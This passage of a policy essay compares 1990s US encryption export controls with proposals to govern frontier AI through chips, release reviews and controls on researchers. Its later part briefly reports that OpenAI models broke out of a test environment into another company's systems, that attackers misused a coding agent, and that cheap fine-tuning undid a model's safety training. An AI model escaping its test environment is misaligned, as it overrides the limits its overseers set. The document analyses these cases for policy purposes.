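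Blaze believes Clipper would have failed even without the flaw he found. Software was making encryption almost free, while Clipper required a special chip. The escrow databases would have been an attractive target for spies. Buyers also had to trust an algorithm the NSA had designed in secret, and criminals had an obvious reason to buy something else.

### The 1996 report and key recovery

Congress had asked the National Research Council for an independent study of encryption policy. The study, published in the summer of 1996, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Critics of the government had expected little from it. Diffie and Landau recall in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002) that many of the 16 committee members were former officials, including the chairman, Kenneth Dam, who had been a senior State Department official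 under President Reagan.

The National Research Council recommended that the government relax export controls progressively but not eliminate them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit encryption products easily if they gave the government full technical specifications, and that the remaining controls would "buy time" for intelligence agencies to develop other methods. It opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow because nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve law enforcement's most serious problems.

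Thirteen members had security clearances and could see the secret evidence. They concluded that classified details mattered in particular cases but were not essential to the general debate. The finding was useful because the academics who negotiated with the NSA over prepublication review in 1980 had no such access.

Diffie and Landau write that the study had no discernible immediate effect. That claim is a little too strong, or at least hard to establish. That November, Commerce Department rules eased exports of 56-bit encryption, but only for companies that committed to key recovery, a later name for key escrow. The administration offered the key length the committee wanted, but on a condition that went against its advice.

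### Breaking a 56-bit key

In 1998, officials were still arguing that 56-bit encryption was too strong for the police. The EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) quotes Senate testimony that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months. Dr. Dobb's Journal (1998) reports that in June Robert Litt, a Justice Department official, denied that the FBI could break DES, the standard 56-bit algorithm.

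The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, built a machine to prove that DES was much easier to break than this. EFF announced in July 1998 that the machine had taken less than a year to build and cost under $250,000. It was an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, and it tried 88 billion keys a second. In a public contest, it found the right key in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the Internet.

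At that speed, the machine would have tried only about a quarter of the possible keys in 56 hours, so finding the right one that soon was somewhat lucky. The average search took about four and a half days. By Crowell's figures from a year earlier, 250 workstations would have needed 41 years.

This result undermined the 56-bit limit, because businesses could no longer regard DES as safe for valuable secrets, nor could officials describe it as practically unbreakable. EFF published the machine's design only on paper, because posting it on the Internet might have violated the export rules.

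Two months later, on September 16, Gore announced new rules in the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998). The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) eased the export of 56-bit products and dropped the requirement for key recovery plans. It also eased exports of any strength to certain kinds of customer. In easing the 56-bit controls, the government was giving up control over encryption that a small nonprofit could already break. The nonprofit's machine may have influenced the decision, but officials had been negotiating with industry for months, and the timing alone does not prove a connection.

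### From the SAFE Act to the January 2000 rule

Some members of Congress had been trying to change the rules since 1996. Their bills, later called the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, would have taken most of the decision away from the president. In 1999 a version of SAFE passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a full House vote.

This record makes the bill look more popular than it was. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre said the chairmen of the House intelligence and armed services committees had supported the Pentagon's request for protection from such legislation. According to Diffie and Landau, the bill never came close to the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

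On September 16, 1999, before the House voted, the administration announced that it would remove most of the controls itself. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Hamre rejected a news report that the White House had sacrificed security to please industry, and said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the policy. He and Attorney General Janet Reno denied that the policy was a relaxation, although Reno had already said in her prepared remarks that it "substantially relaxes export controls".

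The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. The table lists the main changes, as described in official announcements and the Bureau of Export Administration's two rules titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000).

| Rules announced | What became easier | What the government kept |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 56-bit exports | A commitment to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56-bit exports without key recovery plans; any strength for customers such as banks, health companies and online merchants | Licenses for most other strong encryption |
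| September 1999 | Any strength for nongovernment customers; retail products for governments too | One-time reviews, sales reports, and licenses to sell other products to governments |
| July 2000 | Any strength for any customer in the European Union and eight other countries | One-time reviews, but with no waiting period |

The distinction between retail and other products protected the NSA's main interest. Under the January rule, a company could sell a popular operating system with strong encryption to almost anyone, but it still needed a license to sell a foreign government a custom telephone switch. Diffie and Landau point out that national communication systems were the main target of American intelligence. When a reporter asked why sales to governments would still need licenses, the Commerce Secretary mentioned foreign policy, and Hamre said, "Because we insisted on it."

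### Which explanations fit the dates?

Electronic commerce is the explanation for the relaxed controls that the documents support best. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, a report to the president by Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999), described encryption as essential for buying, selling and working online. The order of the changes also supports this explanation, because banks, health companies and online merchants got strong encryption in 1998, more than a year before most other customers.

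The government also needed commercial products with strong encryption. Cohen and colleagues reported that 95% of the Defense Department's communications used public networks or commercial hardware and software. If export rules led American companies to build weak encryption into their products, the department would have to use those products or pay for special ones. This helps explain why the Pentagon wrote a plan that made its own intelligence work more difficult.

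Lobbying was also important, but companies had opposed the rules for years, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. The White House acknowledged working closely with two industry groups, including Americans for Computer Privacy. After the January rule, the Bureau of Export Administration received 19 comments, most of them from companies and trade groups, including IBM, Microsoft and Sun Microsystems.

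By 1999, the industry-backed SAFE bill was nearing a House vote. Diffie and Landau argue that the administration gave in to avoid losing control through a change in the law. Both worked for Sun, which wanted looser rules, but Hamre's account is consistent with theirs. He objected to SAFE because it would have abolished product reviews and sales reports, which the administration's plan kept.

McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted that the bill could explain the reversal, because opponents could filibuster it in the Senate and Clinton had threatened a veto. But a president may prefer a compromise to a veto that angers a major industry, especially if supporters could bring the same bill back the following year with more votes.

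The exact date of the reversal is weaker evidence of the pending bill's influence than it seems. When Gore announced the 1998 changes, he called for a review of the policy in one year, and the reversal came exactly a year later. Officials would have announced something around then even without the bill.

Foreign competition strengthened American companies' argument for relaxing the controls more than it forced the government to act. The George Washington University survey had found hundreds of foreign products, and Cohen and colleagues noted that such products were becoming more sophisticated. But they also said that American companies still led the world in quality and innovation.

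Europe's liberalization explains only the last step in the American relaxation. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits. Diffie and Landau say that cooperation then broke down after Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network that many suspected of commercial spying. But the European Union did not lift its internal controls until June 2000, nine months after the American reversal. The United States matched that decision in July, and the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) gave competitiveness as the reason.

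The lawsuits may have influenced the January 2000 rule, which let people publish most source code freely. Bernstein had won his appeal in May 1999, and the government feared that the Supreme Court would eventually strike down the controls on publishing code. The new rule helped it avoid a final ruling in his case. But the administration had kept its controls after losing in the trial court in 1996 and 1997, and it had eased them in 1998 before the appeals court ruled. The Bureau of Export Administration explained the 2000 change partly as a response to open-source software, which programmers around the world write and share, and did not mention Bernstein.

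The evidence that election politics led to the relaxation is circumstantial. Gore was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, and McCullagh noted that Gore was there around the time of the announcement. But McCullagh thought technology executives cared more about Internet taxes and liability for the year 2000 computer bug than about encryption. Reno remembered about two meetings with Gore on encryption. Gore's campaign did not create the problem, but it may have made the administration more willing to compromise.

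According to the public record, officials were still hoping to find other ways to collect information when the controls were relaxed. Hamre said in 1999 that intelligence agencies "will have to develop new tools", and he expected this to take a lot of research and money. He could have been hiding existing methods, and McCullagh noticed that a companion bill would let prosecutors use decrypted evidence without revealing how they had obtained it. But the idea that the agencies gave in because they already had other methods is mostly hindsight.

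Later events made the explanation more attractive. Blaze found that police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases in one year, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He thought investigators had learned to get unencrypted messages from the sender's or recipient's computer. The figures cover police wiretaps a decade after the reversal, so they are weak evidence of what the NSA could do in 1999.

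### What rules remained?

The January 2000 rule replaced permission with information in most cases. Much of what survived was closer to registration than to licensing.

Anyone who published encryption source code had to send the Commerce Department its web address or a copy, which the department estimated would take five minutes. The code did not need the department's approval, and people who later used it did not have to send another notice. In 2021 the department dropped the notice requirement for code that used standard encryption methods.

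Companies still had to submit most commercial products for a one-time technical review. They could start selling to nongovernment customers 30 days after filing a complete request unless the Commerce Department told them otherwise. Under the State Department's earlier system, an unanswered application had been able to keep a product off the market.

Companies had to report some of their sales after making them, which let the NSA see where strong encryption was going. In 2010 the Commerce Department let companies classify many products themselves instead of waiting for a review, provided they registered first and filed a report every year. It abolished the separate registration in 2016 but kept annual reports for some products.

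The January 2000 rule kept restrictions on encryption exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The list has since changed, but the United States still restricts such exports to some countries.

The changes reduced the need for permission much more than they reduced paperwork. The Bureau of Export Administration expected companies to spend a total of 692 hours a year on its dedicated encryption forms, down from 703, and to save another 200 hours on a general form. But a company that had filed its forms could plan a product without wondering whether officials would allow its export.

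The rule also helped individual researchers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) said that foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed an export license to work on encryption in the United States. Companies could share the technology with them before any review, and could wait to submit the product for review until they wanted to sell it.

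Ruohonen and Kimppa observed in 2019 that the rules were still becoming more relaxed. But the government could still tighten them again, because it had kept records of who made encryption and a legal basis for requiring licenses.

### Which of these pressures exist for AI?

Businesses already depend on frontier AI, so sudden controls can disrupt their work. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026, companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to protect themselves partly by using open-weight models. If those countries switch, American companies could lose foreign customers, as they feared they would in the 1990s.

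The government's own needs create less pressure to relax controls on AI than they did for encryption. Export rules encouraged companies to build weak products, so the Pentagon could not easily get good encryption from the commercial market. But it can get a powerful AI model directly from the developer, even if the public cannot use it. Officials could therefore restrict a model and keep their own access, although hospitals, banks and other organizations might still need it to defend their computers.

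Public evidence of misuse is also better for AI than it was for encryption in 1999, when Reno warned that the new policy would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski can point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations, and the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

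That case supports controls, but not necessarily on researchers. The attackers used a commercial product and disguised their work as a security test. Checks on customers and monitoring for suspicious use would address such misuse more directly than licenses or clearances for the engineers who built the model.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off safeguards without properly isolating the test. The incident is a good reason to have rules on how companies test models, including unreleased ones.

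AI companies are more divided over regulation than the computer industry was. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases. Encryption controls cost every exporter sales, but AI licenses could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some companies' warnings about dangerous AI are partly publicity. Companies that support licensing may still oppose controls on their own staff. They have objected to a plan to bar foreign employees from frontier models, and major companies oppose restrictions on cryptography research.

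The biggest difference between the two cases may be Congress. In 1999 the administration faced a bill that would have taken away much of its power over encryption. The leading AI bills would give the government more power. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. Some members of Congress questioned the June directive, but officials who want to keep their powers over AI have less reason to compromise than Hamre did.

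The courts have put little pressure on the government so far. The only reported lawsuit over the June directive ended without a final ruling after the government relaxed its restrictions, as Bernstein's did. If officials expected to lose another case, they could again relax the restrictions before the court ruled.

Public opinion could work for or against AI controls, depending on their design. Most people in the 1994 poll rejected a system that could have exposed their own phone calls. A license for a large training run would not expose their private communications. A rule that gave the government access to people's conversations with chatbots would be much more like Clipper, and could be just as unpopular.

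## Is cryptography the right comparison for frontier AI?

Encryption is a good comparison for a finished AI model or a published research idea, because people can copy either one almost for free, but not for training a frontier model, which takes a data center full of scarce chips. Nuclear control is a closer comparison for training, but it succeeded mainly because the government could find and guard the materials and plants, and much less because it watched scientists.

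*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. People already use such analogies to justify the rules they want. Vermeer's distinction between physical and nonphysical assets explains much of the disagreement over which analogy fits, since frontier AI involves both.

| Property | Encryption | Frontier AI | Which way it cuts |
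|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | One programmer wrote the first PGP in about six months | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one model | Training is easier to control |
| Computing facilities | A home computer | As many as 100,000 chips or more in one place | Training is easier to control |
| Capable people | A few dozen researchers in 1982, but many programmers who could use their work | Perhaps 150 who could lead a training run, and tens of thousands who could contribute | Unclear, because newcomers learn quickly |
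| Ease of copying | A program fits on a diskette or in a book | The weights fit on a hard drive, but the largest models need expensive chips to run | Released weights are almost as hard to control |
| Defense and attack | Protects whoever uses it, including criminals | Helps people repair software and break into it | More reason for controls, which can also hurt defenders |
| Harm | Lost intelligence and police evidence | Possibly mass deaths | More reason for controls, if the fears are right |
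| Recognizing dangerous work | Usually clear from what the program does | One method can train a medical model or a weapons model | Research is harder to control |

### The case that the analogy holds

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, listed four similarities between AI and cryptography. Both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. The 26 researchers expected these similarities to lead governments toward the controls they had used on encryption. They advised governments to avoid such controls, or at least to be very cautious about them.

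Frontier AI can help protect software. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

*America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency policy advocacy group Coin Center, describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models, but they refused to process the attack commands, so it finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Coin Center thinks the case repeats the lesson of the 1990s. The case is a good argument for letting defenders use capable models, but a government could also do that by giving approved defenders access to closed models.

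Finished models also spread quickly and are cheap to change. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it announced the model in July 2026 (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customization service to undo a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Hardware is the similarity between AI and cryptography that has weakened most since 2018. Brundage and colleagues had already noticed that developers were moving to specialized chips, and they discussed chips that would stop anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original. Nobody could have controlled PGP this way, because it ran on ordinary home computers.

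### The case that it fails

"There is no frontier AI without frontier compute," according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars to develop one frontier model in 2026. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips would be hard to hide because it costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, roughly what 100,000 to 150,000 American homes use.

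These facilities are also concentrated in a few places. According to figures Gomes collected, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. These two governments could therefore supervise most frontier training if they agreed to. No two governments had that much control over the computers that could run encryption.

However, as Kapoor and Narayanan argued, the expense protects a particular capability only for a while. Research cited by Woodward and Rogoyski found that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $300 million to train today would cost about $37 million in two years and less than $5 million in four, even if chips got no cheaper.

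### Ideas need fewer chips than models

Research ideas resemble encryption much more than training runs do. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, which is too much for most individuals but affordable for many universities and small companies. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

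The professor who tests a cheaper training method on eight chips is therefore a realistic example. Even MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep that many chips outside a monitored facility.

Still, an idea that works in a small test may fail in a large model. Scher cites research showing that the benefits of several of the most important methods depend on the scale of training. The professor could publish a promising result without anyone noticing the experiment, but a company that wants to know how much the method improves a frontier model may need a large training run, which is easier to notice because it uses many more chips.

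An encryption algorithm needed no such test. Once a mathematician published a sound method, a competent programmer could turn it into a working product on a home computer. This important difference strengthens the case for controls on AI, but only for controls on large computers.

### How many people could lead the work?

Controls on people would be more practical if frontier AI depended on very few people. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, gave the best-known low estimate in an interview for The Verge's *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (2025). Asked how many people really knew what they were doing, he said there were probably fewer than 150 whom he would trust with a giant amount of computing power to plan and train a frontier model. He added that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable if they worked with enough of that core group.

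Luan had led research at OpenAI and Google, so he knew the field well. He has since left Amazon, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. His figure was a guess in conversation, and it counted the people he would trust with a huge budget. That is a much stricter test than understanding the methods or being able to make a dangerous discovery. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development.

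Luan gave a reason to expect the core group to stay fairly small. The whole team behind a frontier model is producing a single set of weights, so every decision about training affects the others, whereas in ordinary software one person can build the "save" button while another builds the menus. Ten excellent people may therefore do better at training a frontier model than a hundred average ones.

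But he also said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that people from physics and finance become useful very quickly. If a government registered 150 leaders in 2025, some of the most important researchers could be missing from its list by 2029. They would also be harder to reach if more of them worked abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford report which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017.

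The history of encryption is another reason to doubt that a small field is easy to control. Wallerstein counted a few dozen cryptography researchers in 1982, fewer than Luan's 150 AI leaders, and the NSA still could not keep their discoveries secret. The researchers wanted to publish, and after they did, other people could use the results without their help. Controlling the 150 AI leaders could still slow the most advanced training runs, because those need experienced people as well as published ideas.

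### Defense, harm and recognition

Strong encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. It does harm when that person is hiding something the police or an intelligence agency has good reason to read. People can use a capable AI model to attack as well as to protect, so the government has more reason to restrict some uses.

The NSA's position on encryption has in a sense reversed. In the 1990s the agency tried to limit the spread of tools that protected messages, but in 2026 it reportedly asked AI companies to pause research that could break such protection. The harm that the earlier controls did to public security is therefore a weaker argument against a short pause than against a lasting restriction on who may study encryption.

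The possible harm from AI is also much greater than from encryption. An intelligence agency that cannot read one person's messages can look for another way to get the information. Nobody could undo a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, and MIRI's researchers fear human extinction. If these dangers are real, they justify controls that would have been excessive for encryption, but they do not make the controls more likely to work, and a control that fails still has drawbacks.

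Dangerous AI work would also be harder to recognize than encryption was. Officials could usually identify an encryption program by checking whether it kept a message secret, though they still had trouble with borderline cases such as Bernstein's Snuffle.

In AI, a more efficient training method can serve many purposes. Whether it is dangerous depends on who uses it, how many chips they have and what data they train on. Testers can check whether a finished model helps people make weapons, but by then the research is over. This is a reason to review models before release rather than ask officials to judge each research project in advance.

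### Information that is secret from the start

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists, not the government. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues held back papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. One of these papers, described in a government history that Mark and Scher quote, showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The German program had other problems, but this may be the best example of scientific secrecy working. It involved few people, who agreed about the danger and wanted to cooperate.

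The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy compulsory. It created a category called Restricted Data, which in its present form covers three subjects:

- the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons;
- the production of "special nuclear material", such as plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Most government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. Restricted Data is often called "born secret" because it is secret as soon as someone creates it, unless officials have already released that kind of information. The rule applies to companies and universities as well as to the government. Someone who discloses the data intending to harm the United States or help another country can go to prison.

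Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 so that companies could learn enough to build nuclear power plants. Officials can also declassify information if its release would not create an "undue risk". Mark and Scher, who use the law as their model for AI, recognize that it takes far less equipment to develop AI than to build a nuclear weapon.

The law was enforceable because of that equipment. The 1946 act also gave the government ownership of the country's special nuclear material, which companies could not own until 1964. A physicist who worked out how to build a bomb therefore still lacked the equipment and material to build one.

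In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment in which young physicists tried to design a bomb without access to secret information. Three people worked on it over the next few years, and by 1967 they had a credible design. Secrecy had not kept the basic idea from capable newcomers, but they could not have made the plutonium.

An AI version of the law would have much less physical control behind it. A government could guard the largest data centers, but not every group of eight chips. The law would also be harder to write, because "better ways to train general-purpose AI" covers a lot of ordinary computer science, while plutonium production is a fairly distinct subject. Even nuclear secrecy failed in the *Progressive* case.

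Born-secret rules would probably have the most effect inside companies that already want to keep their methods private. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that companies neglect the security of these methods even more than that of their model weights. Scher notes that the most valuable methods are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to protect. Criminal penalties could discourage an employee from selling one to a foreign government. They would have much less effect on a university that independently discovered the same method and did not realize it was secret.

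The political conditions were also unusual. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* cautions against treating nuclear history as a blueprint, because governments adopted the international controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

### Clearances for nuclear scientists

The Atomic Energy Act generally requires a background investigation before a person can see Restricted Data. The Energy Department, which now runs the weapons laboratories, grants a "Q" clearance for the most sensitive nuclear information and an "L" clearance for less sensitive information.

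The government could enforce these clearances because it paid for the laboratories, owned the materials and kept the documents. A scientist without a clearance could not do the experiments or read the earlier results. An AI researcher at a private company can do both without the government's help.

Clearances did not prevent the most important leak from the American bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom British officials had cleared, worked on the project and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely based on the American design. The project had guarded facilities and investigated staff, but a determined rival with its own scientists and uranium still obtained the design.

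Officials also used clearances against people who were not spies. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, citing his character and associations. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. Oppenheimer lost access to nuclear secrets, but he could still lecture and publish on physics. Requiring a clearance for anyone who studies certain AI methods would go further than the government's clearance system for the atomic bomb.

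### Licenses for reactor operators

The nearest nuclear equivalent to licensing individual AI engineers has little to do with secrecy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work the controls of a nuclear reactor, as well as the senior operators who direct them. It works like this:

1. The power company trains the applicant and tells the NRC that it needs another operator.
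2. A doctor examines the applicant, because a sudden illness at the controls could be dangerous.
3. The applicant takes a written exam and an operating test, which includes running a simulated reactor through faults and emergencies.
4. The NRC grants a license for a particular plant. It lasts up to six years and ends early if the operator leaves the job.
5. The operator keeps training, with an operating test every year and a written exam every two years.

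A reactor operator's license covers operating the controls, not knowledge of reactors. People without one can study reactor physics, publish a better design or criticize nuclear power, and students can operate a training reactor under supervision.

This system is easy to enforce because the controls are in a known room at a known plant, and the company risks its own license if it lets an unqualified person use them. Scher adds that the NRC has kept full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

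A government could create a similar license for the few AI jobs that involve starting the largest training runs, moving a frontier model's weights or switching off its safeguards. People in these jobs have specific powers, they work at companies that officials can find, and their mistakes could be serious. Licensing them would also avoid most of the free-speech objections to licensing researchers.

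Deciding what the exam should cover would be difficult. Reactor operators practice for faults that engineers understand well, but AI developers have no comparable list of what can go wrong, and tests from one year could be out of date the next. Hundreds of people also work on a frontier model over many months, so there may be no single operator whose skill would prevent an accident. Requiring the company to have tested security and shutdown procedures might do more good than examining each engineer.

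### People, chips or releases?

Chips and data centers are the best targets for slowing frontier training because they are expensive and hard to move, and because a license for a data center does not depend on anyone's opinions or nationality. A review before release is the last chance to stop people from copying the weights. Controls on people are most useful for protecting the weights before release.

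Encryption is a closer comparison for open-weight models than for models that people can use only online. Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to online-only models with access to GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny access to it in a crisis. This control gave the United States more power than it ever had over exported encryption, but Europe, Russia and China spent a total of tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

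A researcher with a new idea and a few chips is the hardest case for all of these controls, and a control on people may be the only one that could work. Scher doesn't think it would have to catch everyone. If governments made frontier AI research a crime, companies and investors would leave, and many researchers would stop because most people obey the law. Scher informally guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

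If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that now takes one year would take 10 to 100, even with some people breaking the law. But Scher calls the guess speculative, and the slowdown might be much smaller if the people who continued were unusually capable. The slowdown also depends on major countries enforcing a real ban. An American licensing system would allow most of the work to continue.

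### When AI does the research

These controls on researchers assume that people do most of the research. AI companies are working to automate it, and Scher expects AI to do a much larger share within several years. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, so investigators could discover it by noticing that several well-known researchers had disappeared from public life. Once an AI model can do the experts' work, the project will need only the model and the chips.

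A license for human researchers would then miss much of the work. Anyone with the weights could run many copies of an AI researcher, and the copies would be harder to detect than people. Luan's small group of experts would also matter less, because someone without their experience could ask a model to design the experiments.

The encryption weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 are an early example. A clearance rule could limit which employees ask a model to look for such weaknesses and who reads its answers, but it would not stop an uncleared person abroad from giving the same task to an equally capable open-weight model.

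Scher proposes monitoring the AI systems themselves. Companies could check users' prompts and the model's answers for signs of forbidden research. Automated tools could also examine the code for large training runs and report any new method, without showing the rest of the code to human inspectors. This would make it harder to use a discovery made in secret on the largest computers. These checks would raise fewer legal and moral objections than following researchers around.

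The checks would also have gaps. Users could disguise forbidden research as something else, and officials could check only the computers they knew about. Running AI systems on a research problem takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model, so a small hidden data center could be enough for forbidden research.

Some controls on people would still be useful if AI development were automated, because somebody would still have to choose the goal, provide the chips and decide what to do with the results. If a few employees could direct thousands of automated AI researchers, each would have far more power than an engineer does now, so it would become more important to vet them carefully. Licensing everyone who knows how to build AI would become less useful, because people would no longer need that knowledge to do the work.
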